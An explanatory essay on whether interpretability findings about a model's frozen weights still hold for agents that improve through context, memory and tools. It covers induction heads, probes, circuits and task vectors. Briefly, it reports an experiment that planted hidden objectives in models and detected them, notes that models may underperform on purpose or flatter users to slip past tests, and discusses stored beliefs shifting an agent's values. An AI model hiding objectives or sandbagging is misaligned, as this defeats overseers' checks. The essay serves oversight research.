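# Capability gains without retraining: do findings about a model's weights still describe a system that learns from context, memory and tools?

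## What changes and what stays fixed when a model improves without retraining

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its developers train it, which sets the numbers inside it, and then mostly leave those numbers alone because changing them again is costly and complicated. The products they make from the model often keep improving anyway, by taking in longer documents, keeping records of earlier jobs, calling other programs, or splitting a job among several copies of the model. Interpretability research, which looks inside neural networks to find out how they produce their behaviour, developed by studying the trained network on its own. There is therefore some doubt about how far its findings still describe a system that has become much more capable while its network has stayed the same.

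A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it open files, edit them and run tests. Suppose one is given a bug in which a loop skips the last item of a list. The agent fails the tests twice, finds the fix, and saves a note to check the ends of loops first in this codebase. When a similar bug comes up in a new session, the program loads the note and the agent fixes the bug at the first attempt. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes an agent of this kind, which repairs faulty programs, uses the feedback to revise a skill written in plain language, and retrieves that skill when the same family of task recurs.

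Such agents are fairly new. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) recall that the first coding assistants answered questions about a pasted snippet and kept no memory between sessions. Newer assistants search a whole codebase, plan a change in several steps, edit many files and run the result.

### Inside a single session

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing algorithms that transform data in a series of steps, with different parts of the network having learned different steps. The coding agent's weights did not change between Monday and Thursday. Weights are called frozen if they stay as they were at release, whatever the rest of the system learns.

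The context is everything the model takes as input in the current session. For the coding agent, that means its instructions, the bug report, the retrieved note, the test output, and the text it has written so far.

To produce text, the model splits the context into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the model again to get the next one. The temporary numbers that the model computes during a forward pass are called activations. They depend on the input as well as the weights, so Thursday's activations differ from Monday's.

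Tokens influence one another through a mechanism called attention. In each layer the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The token at position i then collects the values of the tokens up to and including itself, and the share it takes from token j is

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m≤i exp(q_i · k_m / √d),

where q_i is the query of token i, k_j is the key of token j, and d is the length of these lists. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share. Text that arrives later does not alter the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the software stores them and saves the model from computing them again. This store is the key-value cache. It is easy to mistake for a kind of learning, because it grows during a session and shapes everything the model writes next. But it consists of activations, and if someone wiped it the model could rebuild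 it from the same text with the same weights. When the agent takes in Monday's note, the note becomes keys and values in every layer, and later tokens draw on those.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. That text is the chain of thought, and it does more than explain. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, trace how information can move through a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. Within the network it moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens. Nothing that a high layer has computed can get back down to a low layer, except as a written token, which enters at the bottom on the next pass. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text at some point, and the chain of thought serves as working memory. (Other reasoning that matters may still stay in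 the activations, as Korbak and colleagues point out.)

### Two ways to change the output

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, use a compact notation for all this. The model's output is a draw from

P(X | θ, C),

the probability of an output X given the weights θ and the context C. Because the model writes one token at a time, the expression unfolds into a product:

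P(X | θ, C) = P(x₁ | θ, C) × P(x₂ | θ, C, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, C, x₁, x₂) × …

Each token joins the context for the next, which is how a chain of thought comes to affect the answer that follows it.

There are then two ways to change what the model does: further training, which changes θ, and prompts, retrieved notes and tool results, which change C. For an agent that learns only through C, Xu and colleagues write θ_t = θ₀, meaning that the weights in session t are the same as at the start. *Memento-Skills* (2026) presents an agent that builds its own library of skills, and adds the symbol M for that library. The agent reads a relevant skill from M, uses the frozen model to act on it, and uses the feedback to write an improved version back into M.

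In the running example, Monday's output came from P(X | θ₀, C_Mon) and Thursday's from P(X | θ₀, C_Thu). Apart from the bugs, the two contexts differ because M gained a line in between. Deleting that line would return the agent to Monday's chances of success, which is roughly why Xu and colleagues call such a store a memo. Because P is a probability distribution, the agent might have fixed Thursday's bug without the line, so evidence of a gain has to come from success rates over many attempts.

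The notation describes only one call to one model. A working agent makes many calls, and tools such as test runners and search engines do their own computing outside the formula. The software that selects notes from M may also contain a small trained model, whose weights can change with experience while the language model's weights stay fixed. Xu and colleagues count anything durable that learning alters as part of θ, including a trained selection policy. Here, θ means only the language model's weights.

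### Four sources of gain

Gains without retraining make up a growing part of progress in AI, though it is hard to say how large a part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training (the refinement of a model after its first, largest round of training) and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. This finding covers more than improvement with frozen weights, because post-training changes the weights, and models that make good use of extra computation have usually been trained to do so.

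What can improve a system after release falls under four heads:

| Source of gain | What changes | How long it lasts | Weights θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The material in C | The current session | Frozen |
| External memory | A store outside the model, whose contents the software loads into C | Across sessions, until someone edits or deletes it | Frozen |
| Tools and scaffolds | The software that assembles C and carries out the model's actions | As long as the software stays in place | Frozen |
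| Continual learning | Text, stored vectors or the weights themselves | Across sessions | May change |

With a long context, the coding agent could start Thursday's session with the whole codebase and fifty worked repairs already loaded. If this material helps it do better on the fifty-first repair, that is in-context learning, which means improvement on a task caused by material in the context, with no change to the weights.

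An external memory, such as the agent's file of notes, can improve a frozen model's results. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a frozen model stored verdicts on its past attempts and the corrections it later received. With Mistral Large as the model, its success rate on a single attempt was 2.6 times that of a baseline that looked things up in a fixed collection of documents. The improvement also appeared with Claude Sonnet 5, and the memory made it possible to solve 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. A memory can also do harm. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* gives the example of a repair rule that an agent learned from bugs at loop boundaries. A shared memory then adds the rule to prompts for ordering bugs, where it may not apply.

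A scaffold is the software around the model that assembles its context, calls tools, manages memory and coordinates several model calls. For the coding agent, it includes the code that runs the tests and pastes the results back into the context. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. In larger scaffolds, one copy of a model may divide up the job, put intermediate results into a shared memory, and leave tool use to another copy.

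Continual learning is any lasting learning from experience after release. It overlaps with external memory, and Monday's note counts as both. It is listed separately because it is the only case in which the weights, θ, may also change. For example, a developer could fine-tune the model (train it further) on a month of the agent's repairs, and its weights would then differ from the ones researchers had examined.

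### The worry about earlier findings

This matters for safety because some researchers hope to discover a model's goals by looking inside it. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2025 that dealing with risks such as deception and power-seeking will require seeing inside models much more clearly than is now possible. Others fear that a jump in ability would make earlier findings obsolete.

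*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted hidden objectives in two models, one from the Mistral family and one from Qwen, by merging small sets of extra weights into them. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert brand, argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, and slip in advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The researchers then searched the part of each model's activations that a set of features from reference models did not explain. They found patterns that were on average between 5.2 and 21.8 times as active when a model displayed an objective as in matched controls. The planted behaviour appeared in every test answer until the researchers suppressed those patterns while the models wrote, after which it appeared in none. The objectives were in the weights, however, so the experiment did not test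 whether the method works for a goal kept in a file of notes.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out this fear in an influential July 2022 essay. He expected AI systems to go through a "sharp left turn", in which their abilities quickly extend far beyond their training while their good behaviour does not. He thought many of the gains might not come from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training. He compared this to humans, whose modern abilities lie largely in culture and textbooks rather than in their genes. The essay predates today's note-keeping agents, so applying it to them is an extrapolation.

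No single author sets out the whole worry as it bears on frozen models. The following argument is a reconstruction from several of them:

1. Frozen weights can host abilities that training did not install as such.
2. Knowing the weights does not settle which algorithm the system runs.
3. Readings of activations made before the gain may not carry over to the system after it.
4. Some of what drives the system's behaviour, goals included, sits in stores and tools outside the model.
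5. No other form of inspection covers what has moved.

Therefore, findings from before the gain cannot vouch for the system after it.

The first premise covers more than looking things up. Xu and colleagues accept that a frozen model can infer or apply an abstract rule from C, even one absent from its initial training. For example, if the agent's employer invents a small programming language after the model's release, the agent may be able to write programs in that language with the manual in its context, even though its training data contained none of it.

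The second premise needs little further argument. One note might direct the agent to hunt for a bug by testing older versions of the program, and another to reason backwards from the error message. The same θ can carry out either procedure. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. If the second premise holds, a person with a perfect description of the weights would still need to see the note to predict what the agent will do.

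The third premise is about measurement. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. They train it on a sample of inputs, perhaps short ones, but the coding agent may by now be hundreds of pages into a kind of session that the sample did not include. Soares compares this to scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scans work well for decoding the visual system, but once one species invents language and abstract mathematics, the old tools are no use for reading its thoughts.

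The main source for the fourth is Seth Herd's essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025). An agent that learns on the job will pick up harmless beliefs, such as which folder a report belongs in, but it might also store the belief that "LLM agents are a type of person". If it had learned in training to be helpful and honest towards people, that belief would extend those values to LLM agents without changing any weights. In the coding example, the stored belief might be that users only care whether the tests pass.

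Zhu and colleagues come closest to the fifth premise. They say that existing interpretability tools do not show which memories an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored, and that nothing comparable exists for the messages agents send one another. They add that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of their reasoning and intermediate states. However, they describe a gap in current methods and propose ways to close it, whereas the premise is unqualified and general.

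The argument depends heavily on the premise that no other check covers the notes and the tools. If one did, findings about the weights could still be part of a case for trusting the system, even if we grant the other four premises.

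## What a finding about weights claims, and when it stays true

Interpretability research produces two kinds of finding, which stay true under different conditions. A weight-level finding is a claim about what the weights compute, based on the weights themselves or on circuits, which are sets of connected parts of the network that do a job together. An activation-level finding is a claim about what a pattern of activations represents, based on a sample of inputs.

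A behavioural test is neither of these. The tester picks some contexts C, draws outputs from P(X | θ, C) and scores them, without looking inside the model. Sharkey and colleagues warn that such tests may miss dangerous behaviour, for example when a model underperforms on purpose or tells users what they already believe.

### An induction head

The induction head, described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), is probably the best-known finding about a model's weights. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which apply the same attention formula in parallel with different weights. An induction head works with a head in an earlier layer to find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

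Suppose the coding agent's context contains the function name "parse_header", which the model splits into "parse_" and "header". Some pages later the agent has just written "parse_" again. The pair of heads then works as follows:

1. When the model first read the name, the earlier head copied information about "parse_" into the activations of the next token, "header".
2. The later head computes its keys from those activations, so the key of "header" now amounts to "the token before me was parse_".
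3. At the second "parse_", the later head computes a query that amounts to "find a token that came after parse_". Query and key match, and most of the attention goes to "header".
4. The later head copies the value of "header" to the current position, which makes "header" more likely as the next token.

In symbols, the rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. It holds for more or less any A and B, including a function name invented after the model was trained, so it is a simple form of in-context learning.

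Researchers worked out this mechanism from the weights of two-layer transformers that contain only attention. Larger models also contain blocks of artificial neurons, which make that analysis much harder. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads in large models by what they do: they raise the probability of the right continuation when the model reads a repeated sequence of random tokens. The researchers rated their evidence that such heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and correlational in large ones. The term "induction head" therefore refers to a finding about the weights in tiny models, but to something closer to a behavioural test of one component in large ones.

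Later work has narrowed this gap a little. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. It compared heads in the same layers and found that those showing the induction pattern had stronger connections, in the weights, to the earlier heads that copy the previous token.

### A truth probe

To build a probe for truth, a researcher collects statements, labels each one true or false, runs them through the model, and records the activations h at some layer. The researcher then fits a direction w and an offset b so that

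p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

comes out high for the true statements and low for the false ones. If the probe also does well on statements that it did not see during fitting, it is possible to decode truth from that layer, at least for statements of that sort.

Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal effect on the output, and that with so many activations, some will correlate with the labels by accident. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about a model's internals by the evidence behind them. A probe supports the claim that a property can be predicted from the activations. Steering, which means adding a direction to the activations, supports the claim that this intervention changes the model's behaviour on the prompts tested. Neither is enough to conclude, for example, that the model computes with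 a general concept of truth.

### Still true, still applicable, still an explanation

People who argue about whether old findings still hold often conflate three questions: whether the finding is still true, whether it still applies to the inputs the model now processes, and whether it still explains the behaviour we care about.

If the weights are frozen, a correct finding about them stays true, because θ_t = θ₀. Nothing the coding agent writes in its notes changes the weights, so an induction head that was there on Monday is still there on Thursday.

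A finding can remain true without applying to a particular situation. The induction head only has an effect when the current token has occurred before, so it may matter a lot in a session full of repeated function names but hardly at all in the first lines of a new file. Even when the finding applies, it may not explain much. When the agent fixes Thursday's bug, the head could account for its spelling the function name correctly, but not for its decision to check the end of the loop first, which came from the note. Similarly, someone who knows how a programming language's interpreter works can explain only part of a program's behavior without seeing the program.

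For the truth probe, the questions are harder to separate. The direction w sorted one sample of statements with a certain accuracy, and that will always be true of these weights. But people want w · h to track truth on new inputs, which is a claim about applicability from the start. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which probes failed once the inputs changed, and some probes reverse their meaning within a single conversation.

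Correct findings about a frozen model's weights stay true. The worry must therefore be that they stop applying, or that they still apply but no longer explain what matters.

### Circuits depend on the prompts used to find them

Most published circuits are weaker findings than the two-layer induction head, because researchers find them by experimenting on prompts rather than by reading weights. They choose a task, write prompts for it, and treat the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and blocks of neurons and whose edges carry information between them. Then they run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted version that lacks the crucial information, swap activations between the two runs, and keep the edges where a swap changes the output.

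A circuit finding shows that certain edges matter on the prompts tested. The weights behind those edges are permanent, but the claim that those edges perform the task generalises from a sample. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can approximate the model well on average over a task but poorly on any individual prompt. The wording of papers can hide this limitation. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, for instance when a paper refers to "the circuit" for a behaviour. They attributed this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable results.

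Several studies in 2026 measured how much circuits change with the prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt in a standard task, indirect object identification. Given a prompt such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the model should continue with "Kelly". The prompts came in two name orders and 15 wordings. In GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied model, the circuits split cleanly into two groups according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they formed more and smaller groups, which followed the wording instead.

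The differences were largely in the signals passed between components. In GPT-2, one head moves the correct name to the output for both name orders, but it receives quite different signals in each. When the correct name comes second, as "Kelly" does, earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair. When it comes first, that mark doesn't help, and the head relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure. A list of the heads involved would look much the same in both cases, so it wouldn't show this difference. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, so Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive. They found something similar in a multilingual model, which reused its components across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, though some of the signals were specific to each language.

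*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) presents a method that groups prompts without task labels. On GPT-2, the method separated name prompts with two people from those with three, although some of its other groups combined several variants of a task.

These results suggest that a model has many mechanisms for what humans would call one task. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. They used a pure copying task, which is what induction heads specialise in. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and has to produce the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. For each of five Pythia models they extracted three circuits per condition, 75 in all, with ACDC, a program that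 deletes edges as long as the output barely changes.

The table gives the overlap between circuits, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that occur in either. It also gives the accuracy of circuits from the rarer words when tested on the more common ones, and vice versa.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Rarer-word circuits on commoner words | Commoner-word circuits on rarer words |
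|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

In the largest model, even two extractions from the same band overlapped by less than 0.4. Changing the band lowered the overlap only slightly. Changing the extraction method also had a large effect. Circuits of the same size from a different program overlapped with ACDC's by 0.28 to 0.60.

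Yet the circuits mostly did the same thing. Edges that ACDC selected for only one band helped on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In every model with more than 70 million weights, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different components, and their methods detected that difference. They conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable routes through the same mechanism.

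This supports the idea that there is a stable mechanism to find, but it gives less support to any single published circuit. A circuit extracted on one kind of input can leave out edges that the model needs on another. This is probably why Pythia-1.4B's circuits extracted on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer words, while the full model scored at least 92.9% on every frequency band. The usual scoring method can hide such omissions because it keeps all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the extraction program did not select. In Pythia-1.4B, scoring this way raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points.

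The two main studies disagree less than they seem to. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how rare the words were, while Franco and colleagues changed the structure of the sentences but did not test whether a circuit from one structure would work on another. A new note in an agent's memory is more like a change of structure, so I expect the mechanism to vary with it in at least some cases. But neither study used anything like an agent's context. The copying prompts were 21 tokens long, and the name prompts were a sentence or two.

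### Reading the weights for every input

The best reason to work from the weights is that they determine how the model responds to every input. Suppose training left the coding agent with a mechanism that adds a security hole whenever a certain company's name appears in the context. If no tester thinks of that name, the agent passes every behavioural test, and no probe or circuit built from ordinary prompts will detect the mechanism. But the mechanism is still in θ, so someone who could read θ completely would find it.

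A complete account of the weights would also cover contexts that do not exist yet, because it would describe P(X | θ, C) for every C, including notes the agent has not yet written. Given any one of those notes, we could work out what the model would do with it. This directly answers the worry about frozen models. If such accounts were available, findings made before a gain in ability would remain very useful after it.

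Olsson and colleagues describe a near-complete account of attention-only models with one or two layers. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tried a slightly more realistic model, a one-layer transformer with neurons and 2.9 million weights.

Their approach relies on the way the parts of a transformer communicate. Each part adds its output to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and later parts read from it. If part i writes in the direction w_i and part j reads in the direction r_j, the direct effect of i on j is

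V_ij = r_j · w_i.

This number is called a virtual weight because it is calculated from the model's stored weights rather than stored itself. It does not depend on the prompt, so a full table of virtual weights would be a sort of wiring diagram that holds for all inputs.

The residual stream has too few dimensions to give every token and feature a direction at right angles to all the others. In this model it had 256 numbers per token, which allows at most 256 such directions. But the model had 4,096 possible tokens, and Turner and colleagues described its neurons with another 4,096 features (patterns of activation that are easier to interpret than single neurons). Directions therefore overlap, and r_j · w_i is often well away from zero for two unrelated parts. Virtual weights that are useless or harmful because of this overlap are called interference weights.

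For example, the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by writing "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight directly connecting "IN" to an output is the one for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths through the model outweigh this connection. Someone who read the weights naively would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to predict "utions" after "IN", a rule that only makes its predictions worse.

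Turner and colleagues tried to filter out the interference by scoring each virtual weight on how much it changes the model's outputs. Deleting the lowest-scoring 70% raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by only about 0.01 from about 3.33 at the end of training. Deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the full table has roughly 331 million entries, so the remaining 15% is still about 50 million, 17 times the number of weights in the model. They suspect that a better score wouldn't help much, and that progress will need a better choice of parts to connect in the diagram. Their measures also scale badly to frontier models.

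The score is also an average over some 537 million tokens of training text, which I think is a more serious problem for the argument from coverage. If two features never occur together in that text, the connection between them scores zero and the filter removes it, even though they might first occur together in an agent's long, unusual session. The unfiltered diagram covers all inputs but is unreadable, and filtering makes it more readable but dependent on a sample again. Interference was the original reason these researchers turned to tracing circuits one prompt at a time.

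Another approach is to take the weights themselves apart. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a four-layer model with 67 million weights. They wrote each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ,

where piece c reads from the direction v_c and writes to the direction u_c. They then trained the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them for any given token and can do without the others. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, of which an average token needed 205.

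The important condition is that one can remove the unneeded pieces in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output. Otherwise it would be possible to cheat by making up a separate piece for each training example, which would reproduce every output and say nothing about how the model works. If the condition holds, explanations add up. Suppose the pieces in S₁ explain the output on x₁ and those in S₂ explain the output on x₂. The two sets together should then still give the right output on both:

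f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂).

One could start from single prompts and build up, step by step, to an account of the whole model.

At present the condition holds only loosely. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unneeded pieces, and measured how far the output probabilities moved (0 means no change). The shift was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. They are not sure how much robustness is necessary, since some of these combinations of removals may never matter in practice. The explanations also leave out a lot. With only the pieces counted as needed for each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training computation.

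By changing what a single piece writes, Bushnaq and colleagues made the model tend to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They acknowledge that they picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. Still, they correctly predicted a change in behaviour from the weights.

Model size may be a smaller obstacle than dependence on inputs. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed weights in Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times larger. They tied each piece of the weights to the activation features that it reads or writes, which narrows down the many possible ways of splitting a matrix. But activations only exist when a model processes input, so this method also depends on which inputs the researchers chose.

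## Algorithms that a model learns from its context

The first premise of the worry is that a model with frozen weights can have abilities that training did not directly install. In-context learning is the obvious way for a model to gain them. But examples in a prompt can improve a model's results without teaching it anything, because they may only show it which of its existing skills to use.

Suppose the coding agent's context contains twenty old bug reports, each labelled "urgent" or "minor", and a new report that it has to label. A model that has read many bug reports can probably already tell urgent ones from minor ones, and it uses the examples mostly to learn what sort of answer to give. But if the employer labels reports by an odd private rule, the model has to work out the rule from the examples.

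### Telling selection from learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these two processes task recognition and task learning. A model that only recognises the task makes use of the example inputs x_i and the example labels y_i, but it ignores which label belongs to which input:

p(y | x, {(x_i, y_i)}) = p(y | x, {x_i}, {y_i}).

To separate the two, experimenters change the labels. The table shows the options for a prompt that asks whether film reviews are positive or negative.

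| Labels in the prompt | Label on a glowing review | What the result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | Recognition and learning together |
| Random | "positive" or "negative", by chance | Recognition only, since there is no rule to learn |
| Abstract | "0" or "1", assigned afresh for each prompt | Learning, since the labels have no meaning of their own |
| Flipped | "negative" | Whether the examples can override what the model learned in training |

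Pan and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 classification datasets, using the first three kinds of label. With random labels, accuracy hardly depended on the size of the model or the number of examples. Given eight examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat chance by about 10 percentage points. With abstract labels, small models did poorly however many examples they had, while large models kept improving as they were given more. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to do as well with abstract labels as with correct ones.

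Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models examples with flipped labels. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score close to zero. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models at the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models mostly kept giving the ordinary answers. So did versions of Google's PaLM with extra training in following instructions, which never fell below chance, while the versions without that training fell as low as 31%. Large models don't always follow the examples either. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually learn flipped labels significantly less well than normal ones.

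Abstract labels are a fairly weak test of learning, because a model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only has to discover that "0" means good. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that large models may be mapping the new patterns back to concepts from training, in which case task learning would be an advanced form of task recognition.

A stricter test uses inputs that have no meaning either. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, built tasks out of random tokens for the Pythia models. In one, the prompt contains lines such as "40 ids node -> ids" and "Tim crane yes -> crane", and the model has to infer that it should copy the second token. These sequences are very unlikely to have been in the training data, yet the models could detect and follow such patterns. But they did worse when the tokens were rare. A program that copied the second item of a list would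 work equally well on rare and common items, so Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but less than a symbolic algorithm.

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Process Learning*, went further and replaced words with tokens the model had never seen. A model stores a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and the researchers used random numbers instead. People can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug" without knowing the word. Early in training, small BERT-style models could do this too, as judged by a probe that predicted parts of speech from their activations. By the end of training, the probe's accuracy on random embeddings had dropped to chance. Pythia-1.4B showed a similar decline. As a model stores more about individual words, it seems to rely less on the structure of the sentence around them.

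The first premise therefore holds in a limited form. A model can pick up a rule that was not in its training data, but it does so with abilities it acquired in training, and these work best on familiar material. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) states more generally that the tasks a model is given in use cannot be completely unrelated to those in training. A newly invented programming language probably meets this condition, since its manual would explain loops and functions in ordinary English. Most of these experiments used models that are now several years old. Learning from abstract labels improved with model size in all three families that Pan and colleagues tested, so current models are probably better at it.

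### Heads for recognising and heads for learning

If recognition and learning are different processes, they might use different parts of the network. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) looks for attention heads that specialise in one or the other, mainly in Llama 3 8B. Each output token has a direction in the model's activations, and moving the activations in that direction makes the token more likely. The directions for the labels "positive" and "negative" span a small subspace. A head counts as a recognition head if a large part of its output lies in this subspace, because such output favours both labels over other words. A head counts as a learning head if the part of its output inside the subspace points towards the correct label and away from the wrong one.

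The two groups overlapped little. Induction heads mostly belonged to the recognition group. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning. So induction heads, the best-known mechanism of in-context learning, seem to help a model find the set of possible answers more than choose among them.

A head's role can also depend on what feeds into it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to label handwritten characters, with two labelled examples in each context. At first the models took the pairing of character and label from the context. Later they switched to a hybrid strategy, in which they remembered the pairing from training but still needed the right label to appear somewhere in the context. The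 switch happened because heads in the first layer began attending to different tokens, while the heads in the second layer hardly changed. Someone who examined only the second layer would have found the same induction heads before and after, and could easily have missed that the model had stopped learning from its context.

### Vectors that carry a task

Wherever the model works out the task, the result has to reach the token where it writes its answer. Two papers from 2023 proposed that it travels as a single compact vector of activations. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, extracted such a vector as follows:

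1. They gave the model examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →".
2. They recorded the activations of the last arrow at a middle layer. This is the task vector.
3. They ran the model again on "Corn →" alone, with no examples, and overwrote the arrow's activations at that layer with the task vector.

If the vector carries the task, the model should answer "Yellow". Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this procedure kept around 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with the examples in the prompt. With neither the examples nor the vector, they reached only 10–20% of that accuracy. The vector could also override the examples. In one test, the prompt showed verbs changed to the past tense, but the injected vector came from a task that changes verbs to their "-ing" form. The model wrote the correct "-ing" form 95% of the time.

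Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from individual attention heads. They shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed a rule, then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. If this made the right answer more likely, the head was carrying information about the task. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, they summed the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect to get the function vector. Adding it to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. In the largest Llama 2 model, where they used 100 heads, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.

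Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lost most of their effect when added in late layers. They infer that the vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out, rather than performing the task itself. On that reading, the vector is like the name of a function in a program, and the weights store the function. This fits the tasks they used, such as antonyms and capital cities, which a model has already learned in training and only has to select. The results are less informative about rules that were not in the model's training.

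A vector of this kind would be very convenient for safety research, because an inspector could read it mid-session to find out what task the agent thought it was doing, however long the context. But later tests have been discouraging. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, where the original papers had used a handful. They compared each model's accuracy with the vector to its accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of model-task combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given share of the five-example accuracy.

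| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The results varied widely between models and tasks, and Da Silva and colleagues could not find out why. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models they tested that had at least 13 billion weights. But a few heads did not always carry the task. When one Mistral model had to name capital cities, the function vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512.

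*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors can steer a model even where the logit lens, a standard tool that translates activations into words, fails to decode them.

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, explain why a fixed vector falls short on harder tasks. Take one attention head and one token of the query. Let u′ be the head's output if it could not see the examples, and u its output when it can. Attention shares always add up to 1, so whatever share the examples receive, the other tokens lose. This gives an exact identity:

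u = w u′ + b,

where w is the share of attention left for tokens outside the examples, and b is what the head collects from the examples. A fixed vector can imitate b, at least on average. But it cannot imitate w, which scales down whatever the head would otherwise have produced and so has a different effect on every input.

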